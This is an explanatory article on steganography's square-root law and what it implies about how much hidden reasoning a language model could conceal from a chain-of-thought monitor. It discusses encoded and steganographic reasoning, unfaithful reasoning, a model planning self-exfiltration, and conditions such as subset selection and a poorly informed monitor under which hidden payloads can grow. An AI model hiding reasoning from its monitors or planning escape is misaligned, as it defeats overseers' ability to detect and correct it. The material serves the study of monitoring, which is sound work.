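# Limits on how much hidden reasoning a long, monitored chain of thought can carry

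## What does it mean to hide reasoning in a monitored transcript?

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something innocent-looking, such as a letter or a photograph, so that an outsider does not know there is a message. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) retells Herodotus's story of a warning about Xerxes that reached the Greeks underneath the wax of a writing tablet. Steganography now matters to AI safety because language models write out their reasoning on hard problems before they answer, and developers check that text for signs of trouble. A model that could hide part of its reasoning inside the text would defeat the check. The square-root law, a result from steganography theory, limits how much hidden content can escape detection as the text gets longer. Whether the law applies to a language model depends on how models produce text and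 on what counts as detection.

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given all the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The road was wet" it might put 30% on "so", 20% on "and", 5% on "because", and spread the rest over thousands of others. Ordinary software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. The new token joins the text and the process repeats. Two runs on the same question usually produce different wordings, and neither is the only correct one. This variation makes it possible to hide information, because if neither "so" nor "and" would look suspicious to a monitor, the choice between them can encode something the text doesn't state.

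### Why developers read the chain of thought

Most leading models are now reasoning models, which learn to write out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. In training, a correct answer reinforces whatever reasoning came before it. The chain of thought can run to tens of thousands of words, and a model acting as an agent uses tools over many steps and writes more reasoning between actions.

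*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several of the main AI companies and safety institutes, gives two reasons why a model's chain of thought might be worth monitoring. The first is that the model must use it on hard tasks. A transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, passes information through a fixed stack of layers for each token, from first to last. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A single pass therefore allows only a limited number of sequential steps, and a calculation that needs more must at some point go through the text, which serves as the model's memory for intermediate results.

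The other reason is that models tend to think out loud even when they don't need to, and what they write can be startlingly frank. Korbak and colleagues quote reasoning with lines such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". They do not consider this tendency robust, because a future model might learn that someone is reading its reasoning.

Developers now typically have one frontier model monitor another, reviewing both its actions and the reasoning text it plans with, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) call monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases. But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that AISI's tests of models before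 release found many of the properties that monitoring depends on in decline, some faster than they had expected.

### The safety argument, and how hidden content breaks it

Catching a model that writes "Let's sabotage" is useful, but developers would also like a clean transcript to count as evidence that nothing bad is going on. On its face, a clean transcript is weak evidence, because a model's stated reasons can differ from its real ones. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, proposed addressing this problem with a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

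One danger is that a model copies itself off its developer's servers. The first step in ruling this out is to test the model with its chain of thought switched off and show that it cannot plan and carry out the escape, because the reasoning is too long to do silently. The second is to show that the monitor would notice if the model did the planning in its chain of thought. If both hold, a transcript without escape planning means that the model did no such planning, or at least none good enough to work. The transcript does not have to be a complete or honest record of everything the network computed. The model can write padding or settle easy questions silently without weakening the argument.

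Either half can fail. Latent reasoning, which is computation inside the network that never reaches the text, threatens the first half, and models are getting better at it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports AISI's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models in the test could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. The safety argument can survive this for a while, because it only requires that models can't do the dangerous tasks without writing out their reasoning, but the margin is shrinking.

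Hidden reasoning undermines the assumption that a monitor would notice a plan written in the chain of thought. Suppose a model has to use its chain of thought to plan its escape, but a monitor that reads every word sees only an ordinary discussion of unit tests. The model still needed the text to plan, but it would be wrong to conclude from the clean transcript that it had no such plan. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) say in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* that hidden reasoning is essentially the one thing a developer has to rule out for the inference from a clean transcript to hold.

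### Four ways a transcript can mislead

Researchers use overlapping names here, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating evidence about one kind of behaviour as evidence about another.

Unfaithful reasoning is the simplest case. For example, a user mentions that the answer is probably C, and the model picks C because of that remark but writes a neat derivation of C that leaves the remark out. The text omits the real cause rather than encoding it, so even a monitor with unlimited decoding skill could not recover it from the text.

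Encoded reasoning does put the real working into the text, in a form the monitor cannot read. In one experiment by Schulz and colleagues, a model had to keep a running total by writing words with no apparent meaning, each standing for the current value. Anyone can see that such a line is strange, even without knowing what it means. (Schulz's earlier roadmap uses "encoded reasoning" more broadly, to cover hidden writing as well. The narrower sense is more useful where detection is the issue, because a monitor that can see gibberish can raise an alarm about gibberish.)

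Steganographic messaging hides given information in text that looks normal. In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) gave models a sequence of numbers and a question, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast. The model had to answer naturally while encoding the digits in the first letters of its sentences. The message is complete before the model starts to write, so the model only has to fit it in.

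In steganographic reasoning, a model uses content hidden in its visible text to work through a problem. In the coffee example, the concealed digits would now be the intermediate results of a long sum. To produce the third result, the model has to recover the second from its own prose, do the next step of arithmetic, and then write a sentence that encodes the new result and still sounds like advice. Karpov describes this as using two skills together, computing and embedding. According to Schulz and colleagues, nobody had observed steganographic reasoning in a production model as of September 2026.

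Steganographic reasoning would break the safety argument, but the theory of steganography is almost entirely about messages. It measures how many hidden bits a text can carry, whether they encode a password or a step in a calculation. An upper limit on hidden messages also limits hidden reasoning, because the reasoning has to fit into the same space. However, a model might have plenty of room for hidden bits and still be unable to use them to reason.

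### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons set out the standard model of hidden communication in 1983. In Anderson and Petitcolas's description of it, Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape. All their letters pass through the warden, Willie, who will put them in solitary confinement if he detects anything encrypted. Ordinary cryptography hides a message's content but not its existence, so they have to hide their message in a letter that looks harmless.

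Simmons's problem came from arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to verify treaties by putting sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. A sensor was supposed to transmit some facts, such as the number of missiles, but not others, such as their locations. Each side therefore had to study how the other's equipment might send forbidden data hidden inside permitted data.

The harmless letter is the cover, and its length is n, measured in tokens for a language model. The hidden message is the payload, measured in bits. Alice and Bob share a key, secret information that tells Bob where and how to look. By convention, the warden knows the full hiding method but not the key. This is assumed because methods can become known, and because it is hard to say anything definite about a scheme that depends on nobody guessing how it works.

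In a chain of thought, Alice and Bob are the same model at different moments. Alice writes token 500, and Bob reads it before writing token 5,000. The monitor is the warden. It is much less clear what serves as the key. The prisoners could agree on one before their arrest, but a developer can hold a full copy of the model and rerun it, so anything the model knows is in principle also available to the monitor.

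Wardens can also be passive, reading the letters and deciding whether to raise the alarm, or active, changing the letters. Anderson and Petitcolas tell of a postal censor who changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", and then saw the reply "is father dead or deceased?" Schulz discusses the modern equivalent, in which a second model paraphrases the chain of thought before the first model continues from it. If the payload is encoded in the choice between synonyms, paraphrasing may scramble it without changing the apparent meaning. The basic theory deals with the passive case, where the monitor has only the text to go on.

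### Measuring how detectable a payload is

A monitor that only reads the transcript can make two kinds of error. A false alarm occurs when it flags innocent text, and a missed detection occurs when it fails to flag text with a payload. Never flagging anything eliminates false alarms, and flagging everything eliminates missed detections, so a monitor is useful only if it keeps both error rates low. A hiding scheme is safe from detection to the extent that no monitor can keep both low.

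Two quantities from information theory make this exact. The first is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. If the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely words has 2 bits. A choice between two tokens, one of which the model picks 99% of the time, has only about 0.08 bits. The average over a text, in bits per token, is its entropy rate, written h. This rate limits how much hidden information the text can carry, because a message can be hidden only in choices the writer could have made differently.

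The second quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)].

The divergence between P and Q is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The divergences of independent observations add, so a hundred coin tosses have a hundred times the divergence of one.

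The divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 53% of the time is about 0.0026 bits per toss. With ten tosses, the best rule is to call the coin biased if it shows six or more heads. This rule mistakes the fair coin for the biased one 38% of the time and the biased coin for the fair one 55% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. Over 10,000 tosses, the fair coin gives about 5,000 heads and the biased one about 5,300, while chance typically moves either count by only 50 or so. Calling the coin biased if it shows more than 5,150 heads then makes each kind of error only slightly more than once in a thousand trials. The total divergence grows from 0.026 bits over ten tosses to 26 bits over 10,000.

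Christian Cachin built a definition of security on this in 1998. In the same year Anderson and Petitcolas were complaining that steganography had nothing to match Claude Shannon's theory of secrecy, which proves that some ciphers are unbreakable whatever computing power the opponent has. Let P be the distribution of innocent covers and Q the distribution of texts with a payload. In Cachin's terms, a hiding scheme is ε-secure if

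D(P‖Q) ≤ ε,

and perfectly secure if ε is zero, in which case the two kinds of text have exactly the same distribution and no test can separate them. The divergence here is for the whole text, so length counts.

The definition is useful because ε limits how low any detector's error rates can be, since no processing of the text can increase the divergence between the two cases. For example, a monitor that never raises a false alarm must miss at least a fraction 2^(−ε) of the texts with payloads. That minimum is 98% for ten tosses of the coin, but for 10,000 tosses it is below one in 60 million, which is too low to give the hider any protection.

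A small ε therefore makes a payload hard to detect with any test, including ones nobody has invented yet. When ε is large, a good test may exist, but a real monitor has to find it without an exact description of P or Q. Nobody can write down the true distribution of what a model would innocently have said about unit tests, for example.

Even so, the definition makes the risk of hidden reasoning something we can calculate. In *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, Ker (2010) fixes the source of covers, the hiding method and the detection risk the hider will accept, then asks for the largest payload that stays within that risk. A longer chain of thought offers more places to hide things, but it also gives the monitor more text to test. If the scheme is perfect, the extra text doesn't help the monitor, and the payload can grow in proportion to the text. If the scheme is even slightly imperfect,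 the square-root law applies, and a text a hundred times as long has room for only ten times the payload. We therefore need to know how the undetected payload grows with n when a monitored model does the writing.

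## Why would the safe payload grow only with the square root of length?

An imperfect hiding scheme shifts the statistics of a text, for example by making one phrase slightly too common. If the scheme always uses the same fraction of the text, the shift grows in proportion to length. Chance variation in the phrase's count grows only with the square root of length, so the shift becomes detectable in a long enough text. To stay hidden, the writer has to keep the shift within the range of chance, so the payload can grow only with the square root of length.

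### From a remark to a theorem

The idea goes back at least to 1996, when Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* argued that the more text Alice gives the warden, the better the warden can estimate its normal statistics. Alice must then alter the text at a lower rate to stay safe. Anderson wrote that the rate "might even tend to zero," but he didn't work out how fast. He also noted that some channels seemed to accept hidden data at a steady rate.

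The square root result came from studying many covers rather than one long one. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker considered a hider who spreads a payload over a collection of covers and a warden who combines the evidence from all of them. He found that the safe total often grows only as the square root of the number of covers. Ker said in his 2010 talk that experiments in 2004 led him to suspect that capacity grows more slowly than cover size, and that he conjectured the square root in 2005 and first proved a version in 2006.

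*Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (Vlasov, 2019) dates the formal theorem to 2007. The theorem concerns a total of m bits hidden in N interchangeable covers. If m grows faster than √N, some test that combines evidence from the covers becomes almost perfectly accurate. If m grows more slowly, the hider can spread the payload evenly and push the accuracy of every such test towards that of guessing.

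We can treat one long text as a batch of short ones by cutting it into pieces, but the theorem needs the pieces to be independent, and neighbouring parts of a photograph or a text are not. Filler, Ker and Fridrich proved a version that lets each element depend on the one before it (*The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, 2009). Ker usually gets the credit for the law, but Korzhik, Morales-Luna and Nebaeva (2012) write that it already appears in a 2005 paper of theirs.

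### An example with wording choices

Anderson mentioned swapping "is able" for "can" to hide information in text, and warned that Alice must not change the frequency of either phrase enough for the warden to notice. Suppose a text has n places where either phrase would do, and an innocent writer picks "can" at 60% of them, independently each time. A hider uses 10% of the places for a payload, one bit in each. The bits of an encrypted message look like fair coin tosses, so "can" appears in those places only half the time. Over the whole text, its frequency drops from 60% to 59%.

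With 10,000 such choices, the innocent text contains about 6,000 "can"s and the text with the payload about 5,900. Chance typically moves the count by 49 (one standard deviation), so the payload has shifted it by about 2 standard deviations. A monitor that flags every text with fewer than 5,950 "can"s will flag about 15% of innocent texts and miss about 15% of texts with the payload. This test requires only the normal frequency of "can", 60%, and not the key or the places that carry the payload.

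With 1,000,000 choices and the same change rate, the expected counts are 600,000 and 590,000. The standard deviation grows only to 490, so the gap is about 20 standard deviations. Using a threshold halfway between the two counts would misclassify fewer than one in a billion billion texts. To bring the gap back to 2 standard deviations, the hider has to cut the change rate from 10% to 1%. That leaves 10,000 places for the payload, ten times as many as before in a text a hundred times as long.

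| Wording choices (n) | Change rate (β) | Payload in bits | "Can"s in innocent text | "Can"s with payload | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 5,900 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 600,000 | 590,000 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 600,000 | 599,000 | 2 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.001 | 100,000 | 60,000,000 | 59,990,000 | 2 |

Hiding 100,000 bits in a million choices exposed the hider. For that payload to be as safe as the original 1,000 bits, the text would need a hundred million choices. At the same level of risk, doubling the payload takes four times as much text, and doubling the text from 10,000 choices to 20,000 raises the safe payload only from 1,000 bits to 1,414.

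These totals assume that the hider knows the final length in advance and spreads the payload evenly. A hider who puts 1,000 bits into the first 10,000 choices has already used the whole allowance, because a monitor can test that stretch by itself. If the text then continues to a million choices, every further hidden bit raises the risk of detection above the agreed level. This would handicap a model that doesn't know at the start how long its reasoning will be.

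### The derivation

Filler (2011), in *Imperfect Stegosystems*, a doctoral dissertation, proves the law for any cover made of independent bits. Each of the n positions in an innocent cover is 1 with probability p. The hider fills a fraction β of them with payload bits, which are 1 with probability q. The scheme is imperfect, so q differs from p. A monitor without the key cannot tell which positions carry the payload, and from its point of view every position is 1 with probability

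p + β(q − p).

In the example this was 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.59.

The next step is to find the KL divergence between innocent covers and covers with a payload. With natural logarithms, which make the algebra simpler, the divergence for one position is

D₁ = −(1 − p) ln[1 − β(q − p)/(1 − p)] − p ln[1 + β(q − p)/p].

When x is small, ln(1 + x) is approximately x − x²/2. Putting this approximation into both logarithms gives a term β(q − p) from the first and −β(q − p) from the second. They cancel, because any probability that the hider adds to the ones has to come from the zeros. The terms in β² remain:

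D₁ ≈ ½β²(p − q)² [1/(1 − p) + 1/p] = β²(p − q)² / (2p(1 − p)).

The divergences of independent positions add up, so for the whole cover

D ≈ nβ²(p − q)² / (2p(1 − p)).

Multiplying the divergence by 1.44 converts it from nats to bits. For 10,000 wording choices at a change rate of 0.1, the divergence is about 3 bits, so a monitor with no false alarms must miss at least about one in eight texts with payloads. For a million choices at the same change rate, the divergence is about 300 bits, and the share it must miss is practically zero.

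The square root in the law comes from the β² in this formula. Halving the change rate β cuts the divergence per position to a quarter. To keep the total divergence fixed as the text gets longer, the hider has to keep nβ² fixed, so β must fall in proportion to 1/√n. The number of positions used, βn, can therefore grow only in proportion to √n.

Since a large divergence does not by itself supply a test, Filler also gives one that works when nβ² is large. It is the same counting test as in the example. The monitor counts the ones and sets a threshold halfway between the two expected counts, np and np + nβ(q − p). Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random quantity can stray far from its average, and it shows that the false alarm rate is at most

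4p(1 − p) / (nβ²(p − q)²).

A similar limit applies to missed detections. The limit on false alarms is very loose. For a million choices at a change rate of 0.1, it is almost 1% of innocent texts, far more than the test actually flags. But it goes to zero as nβ² grows, which is enough for the proof. Ker uses Hoeffding's inequality at the same point in his proof and gets a limit that shrinks exponentially.

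The theorem has three cases, depending on what happens to β√n as the text gets longer:

- If β√n grows without limit, both error rates of the counting test fall towards zero. This is what happens to a hider who uses any fixed fraction of the text, however small.
- If β√n falls to zero, the divergence also falls to zero, and even the best possible test ends up no better than guessing.
- If β√n approaches a constant c, the divergence approaches c²(p − q)²/(2p(1 − p)). The monitor gains nothing from the extra text, but the hider does not become any safer either.

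People usually mean the last case when they say that the safe payload grows with the square root of length. "Safe" here means that the hider accepts a fixed risk, which can be substantial. In the wording example, c is 10, and the monitor was right about 85% of the time.

Earlier theorists had treated the hiding rate as fixed and studied how quickly the chance of escaping detection shrinks as the cover grows. Ker asks, "If fixed-rate embedding leads to certain detection, why do it?" A sensible hider would lower the rate for longer covers, so bits per pixel, or bits per token, is a misleading measure when the scheme is imperfect.

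### How coding adds a logarithm

So far each payload bit has had its own position. The law limits how much the hider changes, so a hider with a better code can send more information with the same number of changes.

In the first row of the table, the hider fills 1,000 positions with payload bits, but about 500 of them already contain the right word, so only the other 500 change. The choice of which 500 positions to change can also carry information. There are up to 2^2,864 ways to choose 500 positions out of 10,000, so with an ideal code the same 500 changes could carry up to 2,864 bits instead of 1,000. The count of "can"s would shift by the same amount.

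Filler gives the general limit, which is that a hider who changes a fraction β of the n positions can embed up to n·h(β) bits, where h(β) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities β and 1 − β. (In this subsection, h is this function, not the entropy rate of a text.) Even simple codes achieve some of the gain over writing the bits directly. One classic code fits 3 bits into 7 positions with at most one change, while writing them directly takes 1.5 changes on average.

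The gain grows with the length of the text, because each change could go in more places. With a million wording choices, the hider can make 5,000 changes at the same risk, and these could carry up to about 45,400 bits. Each change then carries up to about 9 bits, compared with 5.7 bits in the shorter text. With ideal coding, a text 100 times as long can therefore carry 16 times the payload, rather than the 10 times that the plain square-root law allows.

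When β is proportional to 1/√n, n·h(β) grows roughly as √n log n. The logarithm has a weak effect, rising by only half as n goes from ten thousand to a million, and the payload per position still falls towards zero. Filler stresses that the square-root law properly applies to the number of changes, and that the information they carry can grow by the extra factor of log n.

*Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) compares this result with hidden radio transmission, which also obeys a square-root law but without the logarithm. Both laws follow from the same statistics of hypothesis testing, and the paper attributes steganography's extra logarithm to the absence of noise. A reader who receives every symbol intact can tell exactly what the hider wrote and where. A model rereading its own chain of thought also receives the text intact, so an estimate of how much it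 could hide should include the logarithm unless something alters the text first.

### What sets the root rate

Two texts of the same length can have room for very different payloads at the same risk, even though both payloads grow with the square root of length. Filler introduced the root rate, r, to measure this difference. In the wording example without coding, the hider can place 1,000 bits in 10,000 choices or 10,000 bits in a million, so r is 10 bits per square root of length at a gap of 2 standard deviations.

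The root rate depends on Fisher information, a statistical measure of how strongly a distribution responds to a small change in one of its parameters. Here the parameter is the change rate, starting from zero. If I is the Fisher information per position, then for small β

D ≈ ½nβ²I.

For independent bits, I = (p − q)²/(p(1 − p)), and substituting this gives the formula derived above. Higher Fisher information is worse for the hider because a monitor can estimate the change rate more precisely.

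It has a simple connection to the worked example as well. The gap between innocent texts and texts with a payload, measured in standard deviations, is

d = β√(nI).

In the example, I is 0.042, so β = 0.1 and n = 10,000 give a gap of 2.04. Filler shows that for long covers and small change rates, the gap d alone determines how well the best test can perform. At a gap of 2.04, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of innocent texts catches about 39% of the texts with payloads, and one that wrongly flags 5% catches about 65%. At a gap of 20, either monitor catches practically all of them.

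If each position used carries one bit, the payload is βn, which equals d√n/√I. The root rate is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. Filler also divides by the accepted risk d, so that r depends only on the cover and the hiding method. The example then has a root rate of 1/√I, or about 4.9.

The result depends heavily on the mismatch between p and q. If innocent writers used "can" 51% of the time instead of 60%, the mismatch with the payload bits would be a tenth as large and the root rate would be about ten times as high. At a divergence of 3 bits, the hider could then fill all of about 10,000 choices, and the square root would limit the payload only in longer texts. The law still applies to a scheme that comes very close to the natural distribution, but it may not restrict the payload much at practical lengths.

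For covers in which neighbouring elements depend on each other, Filler derives a formula that separates the contributions to the Fisher information from the cover source's natural sensitivity and from the pattern of changes a hiding method makes. He uses it to compare methods on collections of photographs. Among methods that treat each pixel independently and change its value by at most one step, choosing at random between a step up and a step down was best for large images. Ker thinks the Fisher information could also be estimated directly from data, but calls the computational challenges considerable.

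### Experiments with photographs

Because real covers are not sequences of independent bits and real monitors do not know the exact distributions, researchers have checked the law on photographs, where tools for hiding and detection are well developed. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, Ker, Pevný, Kodovský and colleagues (2008) hid payloads of many sizes in images of many sizes and measured how detectable they were with four detection methods. The results closely matched a square-root law.

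Filler reprints one of these experiments, which used the changes made by F5, a method for hiding data in JPEG images. A JPEG file stores a picture as a set of numbers called coefficients, and F5 makes small changes to those that are not zero. The images had between roughly 16,000 and 250,000 of these coefficients. For each size, the researchers searched for the largest payload that kept the detector's average error rate at 10%, and then did the same for an error rate of 25%. (Guessing gives 50%.)

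If the safe payload grows as a power of n, an exponent of 1 means proportional growth and an exponent of 0.5 means a square-root law. The fitted exponents were 0.532 at the 10% error rate and 0.535 at 25%. Across the range of sizes, a 16-fold increase in the cover let the safe payload grow only a little more than fourfold. Growth as √n log n would have given an exponent of about 0.59 over the same range, so these results are closer to the plain square root.

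By 2019 both hiding methods and detectors had improved. Newer hiding methods concentrate their changes in busy parts of a picture, such as a street, where they are hard to notice, and avoid smooth areas such as the sky. Newer detectors measure far more properties of the image. In an Oxford student project, Vlasov repeated the JPEG experiments with J-UNIWARD, one of the newer hiding methods. Her detector took 22,510 measurements per image, compared with 274 in the 2008 study, and used a simple linear classifier, trained on examples, to separate images with payloads from those without.

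She used two collections of photographs: 9,539 images that a single Flickr user had taken with one camera, and 10,000 images from seven or more cameras. She cropped the first collection to ten sizes, from 320 × 240 pixels up to 3072 × 2304, and the second to eight. She tested four rules for setting the payload, which was either the same for every image size or proportional to √n, √n log n, or n. She also repeated each rule with payloads 30% smaller and 30% larger. The experiments took ten months of computing time.

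As the images got larger, the detector became less accurate with a constant payload and more accurate with a payload proportional to the number of pixels. Accuracy stayed roughly level under both the √n and the √n log n rules, apart from the smallest images in the Flickr collection, which Vlasov treated as outliers. It varied less under √n log n in both collections, as we would expect if modern methods benefit from choosing where to make their changes.

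Her calibration runs also give practical examples of a root rate. In the Flickr collection, hiding 36,223 bits in images of 1056 × 792 pixels gave the detector an error rate of 22%. That is about 40 bits per square root of the number of pixels. In the other collection, 41,287 bits in images of 1792 × 1344 pixels gave an error rate of 20%, or about 27 bits per square root of the number of pixels. With the same hiding method and type of detector, and similar error rates, the Flickr images could hold about 50% more bits per square root of the number of pixels.

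Vlasov trained and tested the detector only once for each combination of collection, image size and payload, so small differences in flatness could be partly due to chance. Cropping may also have changed more than the size of the images, because the centre of a photograph can be busier or smoother than the whole. A more basic limitation is that experiments of this kind test only particular detectors. A better detector could lower the safe payload at every size, but might not lower it by the same factor at each size.

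Specialists nevertheless accept the law for imperfect schemes. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of a quarter of a century of research, presents it as the standard result. *The square root law of steganography* (Ker, 2017) calls it a robust guide when used as a rule of thumb. But *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) points out that it does not give reliable predictions for individual images. That study started from the √n log n rule, which should have kept the risk constant across image sizes, and judged it unusable as it stands because a smooth image is much less secure than a textured one.

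## What has to be true for the square-root law to hold?

The standard version of the square-root law rests on five assumptions:

- The hider alters a cover that already exists.
- Every element changes independently of the others and by the same rule.
- The cover's elements are independent, or each one depends directly only on the one before it.
- The scheme is imperfect.
- The monitor knows the distribution of innocent covers, but not which elements carry the payload.

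If one of these conditions fails, the safe payload may still grow as the square root of length, but with a different root rate. It may instead grow faster than the square root, or stop growing.

### Altering an existing cover

Filler's theorem assumes that a hider takes an innocent cover and modifies a fraction β of it. The proof uses this assumption only to conclude that the statistics of the result lie a fraction β of the way from innocent text to pure payload. A writer who composes from scratch and puts a badly matched payload into a fraction β of the words produces the same mixture, so the law applies to that writer too.

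Composing from scratch gives the hider more freedom. A hider who knows the innocent distribution exactly can choose words that carry the payload without any distortion. The hider can also draw innocent covers until one happens to match the message. Ker points out that this takes a lot of work and requires a very small payload. Each extra bit doubles the expected number of draws, so a 20-bit payload takes about a million.

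### Independent changes under one rule

In Filler's formulation, the hiding method turns symbol i into symbol j with probability βcᵢⱼ, where the constants cᵢⱼ describe the method. This probability is the same everywhere in the cover and does not depend on what happened to the other elements. The payload then shifts the text's statistics in proportion to β and in the same direction throughout, so a monitor can add up the evidence by counting.

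A hider with exactly m bits to place slightly violates this assumption, because using one position makes every other position a little less likely to be used. But Ker's version of the theorem, for m positions chosen uniformly at random, gives the same square-root law.

Choosing positions by looking at the cover matters much more. Craver and Yu showed in *Subset selection circumvents the square root law* (2010) that this can defeat the law when the elements are independent. In the earlier example, the innocent text has "can" in 6,000 of the 10,000 places for "can" or "is able". The hider can put the payload in 8,000 of those places, 4,000 with each phrase. An encrypted message also uses each phrase half the time, so overwriting this subset leaves the expected count of "can" at 6,000. The usable subset, and therefore the payload, grows in proportion to the text.

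In effect, the selection removes the mismatch that made the scheme imperfect, but it corrects only the overall frequencies. If the choice of phrase depends on the surrounding words, overwriting 8,000 choices still disturbs those relationships.

### Covers with a short memory

*The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) assumes in its proof that the cover is a stationary first-order Markov chain. The probabilities for the next element depend only on the current one, and they depend on it in the same way throughout the cover. Filler's statement of the theorem also requires every transition to have a probability of at least some δ > 0, so any symbol can follow any other.

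If the changes are independent and the scheme is imperfect, the theorem gives the same three cases for β√n as with independent bits. To keep the risk fixed, the hider again has to lower the change rate in proportion to 1/√n.

Suppose that writers use "can" and "is able" equally often, but repeat whichever phrase they used last 80% of the time. Random payload bits don't change the expected count of "can", so the earlier counting test can't detect them, but they do interrupt the repetition. If they replace 10% of 10,000 choices, the expected number of repeats falls from 8,000 to about 7,430. The standard deviation is only 40 repeats, so this is a drop of about 14 standard deviations.

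The hider has to cut the payload to about 133 bits to bring the gap down to 2. In a text with a million choices, the limit is about 1,330 bits. The dependence between neighbours lowers the root rate, but a text a hundred times as long still allows ten times the payload.

The general proof works the same way. Filler shows that any imperfect scheme that disturbs a Markov chain changes the frequency of some pair of neighbouring symbols. The monitor counts that pair. The expected count shifts in proportion to nβ, and the proof requires chance variation in the count to grow no faster than √n.

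This part of the proof relies on the assumption of positive transitions, which makes the influence of one element on another decay exponentially with the distance between them. Distant parts of the cover are then almost independent, and chance variations largely cancel out, as they do over many coin tosses. The same decay limits the divergence in the other half of the proof. An altered Markov chain is no longer a Markov chain, so the divergences of separate elements don't simply add up, but the decay keeps the total divergence below a multiple of nβ².

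Positive transitions also rule out changes that expose the hider immediately. If an innocent writer never puts "an" before a consonant but the hiding method sometimes does, a single "an road" proves that the text was altered. To keep the chance of any such error from rising as the text gets longer, the hider has to keep the expected number of errors constant, so the number of safe changes doesn't grow with the text.

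Ker conjectured in his 2010 talk that the law holds for all Markov random fields with exponential forgetting. In a Markov random field, each element depends directly on its neighbours, which can surround it on a grid instead of coming before it in a line. His 2017 paper made partial progress towards proving this conjecture. Vlasov reports that the paper covers Markov random fields including inhomogeneous Markov chains, whose transition probabilities vary with position, and Ising models, grids of two-valued elements that influence their neighbours.

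Ker wrote the 2017 paper because he thought the theorem was too far from practice. He says the law had been proved only for artificial models of covers, which were very different from real digital media. His extension uses richer models, but it still applies to models rather than to real media.

The square-root law can fail if the correlation between a source's choices doesn't fade with distance. Suppose that each writer has a personal rate for "can", which averages 60% but varies between writers with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and that the monitor doesn't know whose text it is reading. A payload with a change rate β of 0.1 lowers the rate by about 1 point, which is well within the normal variation between writers. Even with a million choices, the monitor will be right less than 60% of the time. No other test would do better, because in this model the count of "can" contains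 all the evidence in the text. The hider can therefore keep β at 0.1 and let the payload grow in proportion to length.

### A mismatch that does not shrink

An imperfect scheme changes the distribution of the text. Schemes that make independent changes to a Markov cover are almost always imperfect. Filler proves that such a scheme can be perfect only if neighbouring elements don't depend on each other and the method leaves the frequency of each symbol unchanged, so any dependence between neighbours gives the monitor something to detect.

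The square-root law also requires the divergence to start with a term in β². An imperfect scheme might conceivably be so well balanced that this term vanishes. Its statistics would then shift in proportion to β² instead of β, and the divergence would grow as nβ⁴. Holding the divergence fixed would allow β to fall as slowly as n^(−1/4), so the payload could grow as n^(3/4). Filler rules this out for independent changes by proving that a scheme with zero Fisher information is perfect.

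The assumption also requires, less obviously, that the mismatch stay the same size as the text gets longer. For independent bits, the divergence is proportional to nβ²(p − q)². If the hider can make p − q shrink in proportion to 1/√n, the factor n cancels and β can stay constant. The payload then grows in proportion to length, even though the scheme is imperfect at every length. To achieve this, the hider would have to imitate innocent text more accurately as the text gets longer. Perfect security, where the mismatch is zero, is the extreme case.

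### How much the monitor has to know

The proof assumes that the monitor knows the exact distribution of innocent covers. This is a cautious assumption for a hider, but real monitors know less. Filler notes that the monitor doesn't need the full distribution, only a detector that does better than guessing and becomes more accurate with more evidence.

Ker worked out how much knowledge is enough in a paper for *Information Hiding* (2010), a conference volume edited by Böhme, Fong and Safavi-Naini. Rainer Böhme had pointed out that the law assumed an adversary with a fixed model of covers, when a real one would learn from examples. In Ker's version, covers are again independent bits, but the monitor doesn't know the innocent frequency p. It has s sample bits from the same innocent source and compares their frequency with that of the suspect text. Chance variation in the samples now adds to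 chance variation in the text, so the outcome depends on

β / √(1/s + 1/n).

The monitor succeeds if this grows without limit as n increases, but if it falls to zero, every unbiased test ends up no better than guessing. An unbiased test is one that, for every value of p, is at least as likely to flag a text with a payload as one without. Ker needed this restriction because a detector built for one particular value of p would work very well whenever that value happened to be right.

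In the "can" example, a gap of 2 standard deviations allowed 10,000 bits in a million choices when the monitor knew the 60% rate exactly. If the monitor has to estimate the rate from a million sample choices, the limit rises to about 14,100 bits at the same risk. With only 10,000 samples, it rises to about 100,000 bits.

The square-root law therefore holds if the monitor has samples in proportion to the length of the text, and more than that hardly helps. If the monitor has far fewer, the safe payload grows as n/√s, which is proportional to the length of the text when the number of samples is fixed. A company that runs a language model can generate as many samples as it can afford, but they have to come from a version of the model that isn't hiding anything.

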